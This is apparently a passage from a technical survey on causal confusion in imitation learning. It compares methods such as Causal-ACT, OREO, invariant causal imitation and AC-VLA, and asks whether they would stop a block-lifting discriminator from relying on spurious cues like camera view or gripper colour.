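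Causal-ACT also drops the requirement that each feature describe one thing, and proves that the expert's decision rule is still identifiable in principle. But if one feature responds to both the red cube and an unused cube, no mask can remove only the unused cube. In de Haan and colleagues' MountainCar test, mixing the features lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when the method ran policies, and from −140 to −165 when it queried the expert.

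*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) avoids the search with a method called OREO. It trains an autoencoder that assigns each region of an image one of 512 codes, and regions showing similar objects tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO selects each code with probability one half and hides all regions that have a selected code. On 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, this raised the mean score from 73% to 106% of a human's, and the median from 44% to 51%.

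OREO encourages a policy to use all the objects, whereas a block-lifting discriminator should ignore two of the three blocks. If the blocks have separate codes, random hiding leaves at least one unused block visible in three quarters of the training images and hides the red cube in half of them. It should still make the 100 recorded arrangements harder to memorise, much as augmentation does. Hiding regions wouldn't help with lighting, which affects all of them.

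*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica and Jarrett, 2023) learns a policy from demonstrations in several environments. It separates features shared by all the environments from noise features specific to each one, and the policy uses only the shared features. Applying this approach to a discriminator would also require agent data from each environment, because otherwise the discriminator could use the environment to tell expert from agent. Even with that data, neither this approach nor the IRMv1 penalty would push the discriminator to discard a gripper colour that separated expert from agent in the same way in every environment.

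The copycat adversary has a related difficulty. Its equivalent for a discriminator would predict the domain from the features and the expert label. If all expert frames come from one camera and all agent frames from another, the label alone identifies the domain, so training does not push the encoder to hide the camera. With unskilled recordings from the expert's camera, as in third-person imitation, the "not expert" frames would come from both cameras. The features would then have to hide the camera only among those frames, which conflicts less with recognising skill than hiding it across all the data. The agent's later successes would still need to be kept out of the "not expert" group.

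Large robot policies that follow written instructions learn similar shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes how these policies can learn to associate a task with a particular scene, camera or movement, and notes that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation. It also describes AC-VLA, which withholds the wrist camera's images only while the gripper is closed, because removing an input permanently could discard information that other tasks need. A discriminator could similarly mask the arm during a grasp, when an operator's raised elbow is visible and TRAIL's early frames do not protect against that cue.
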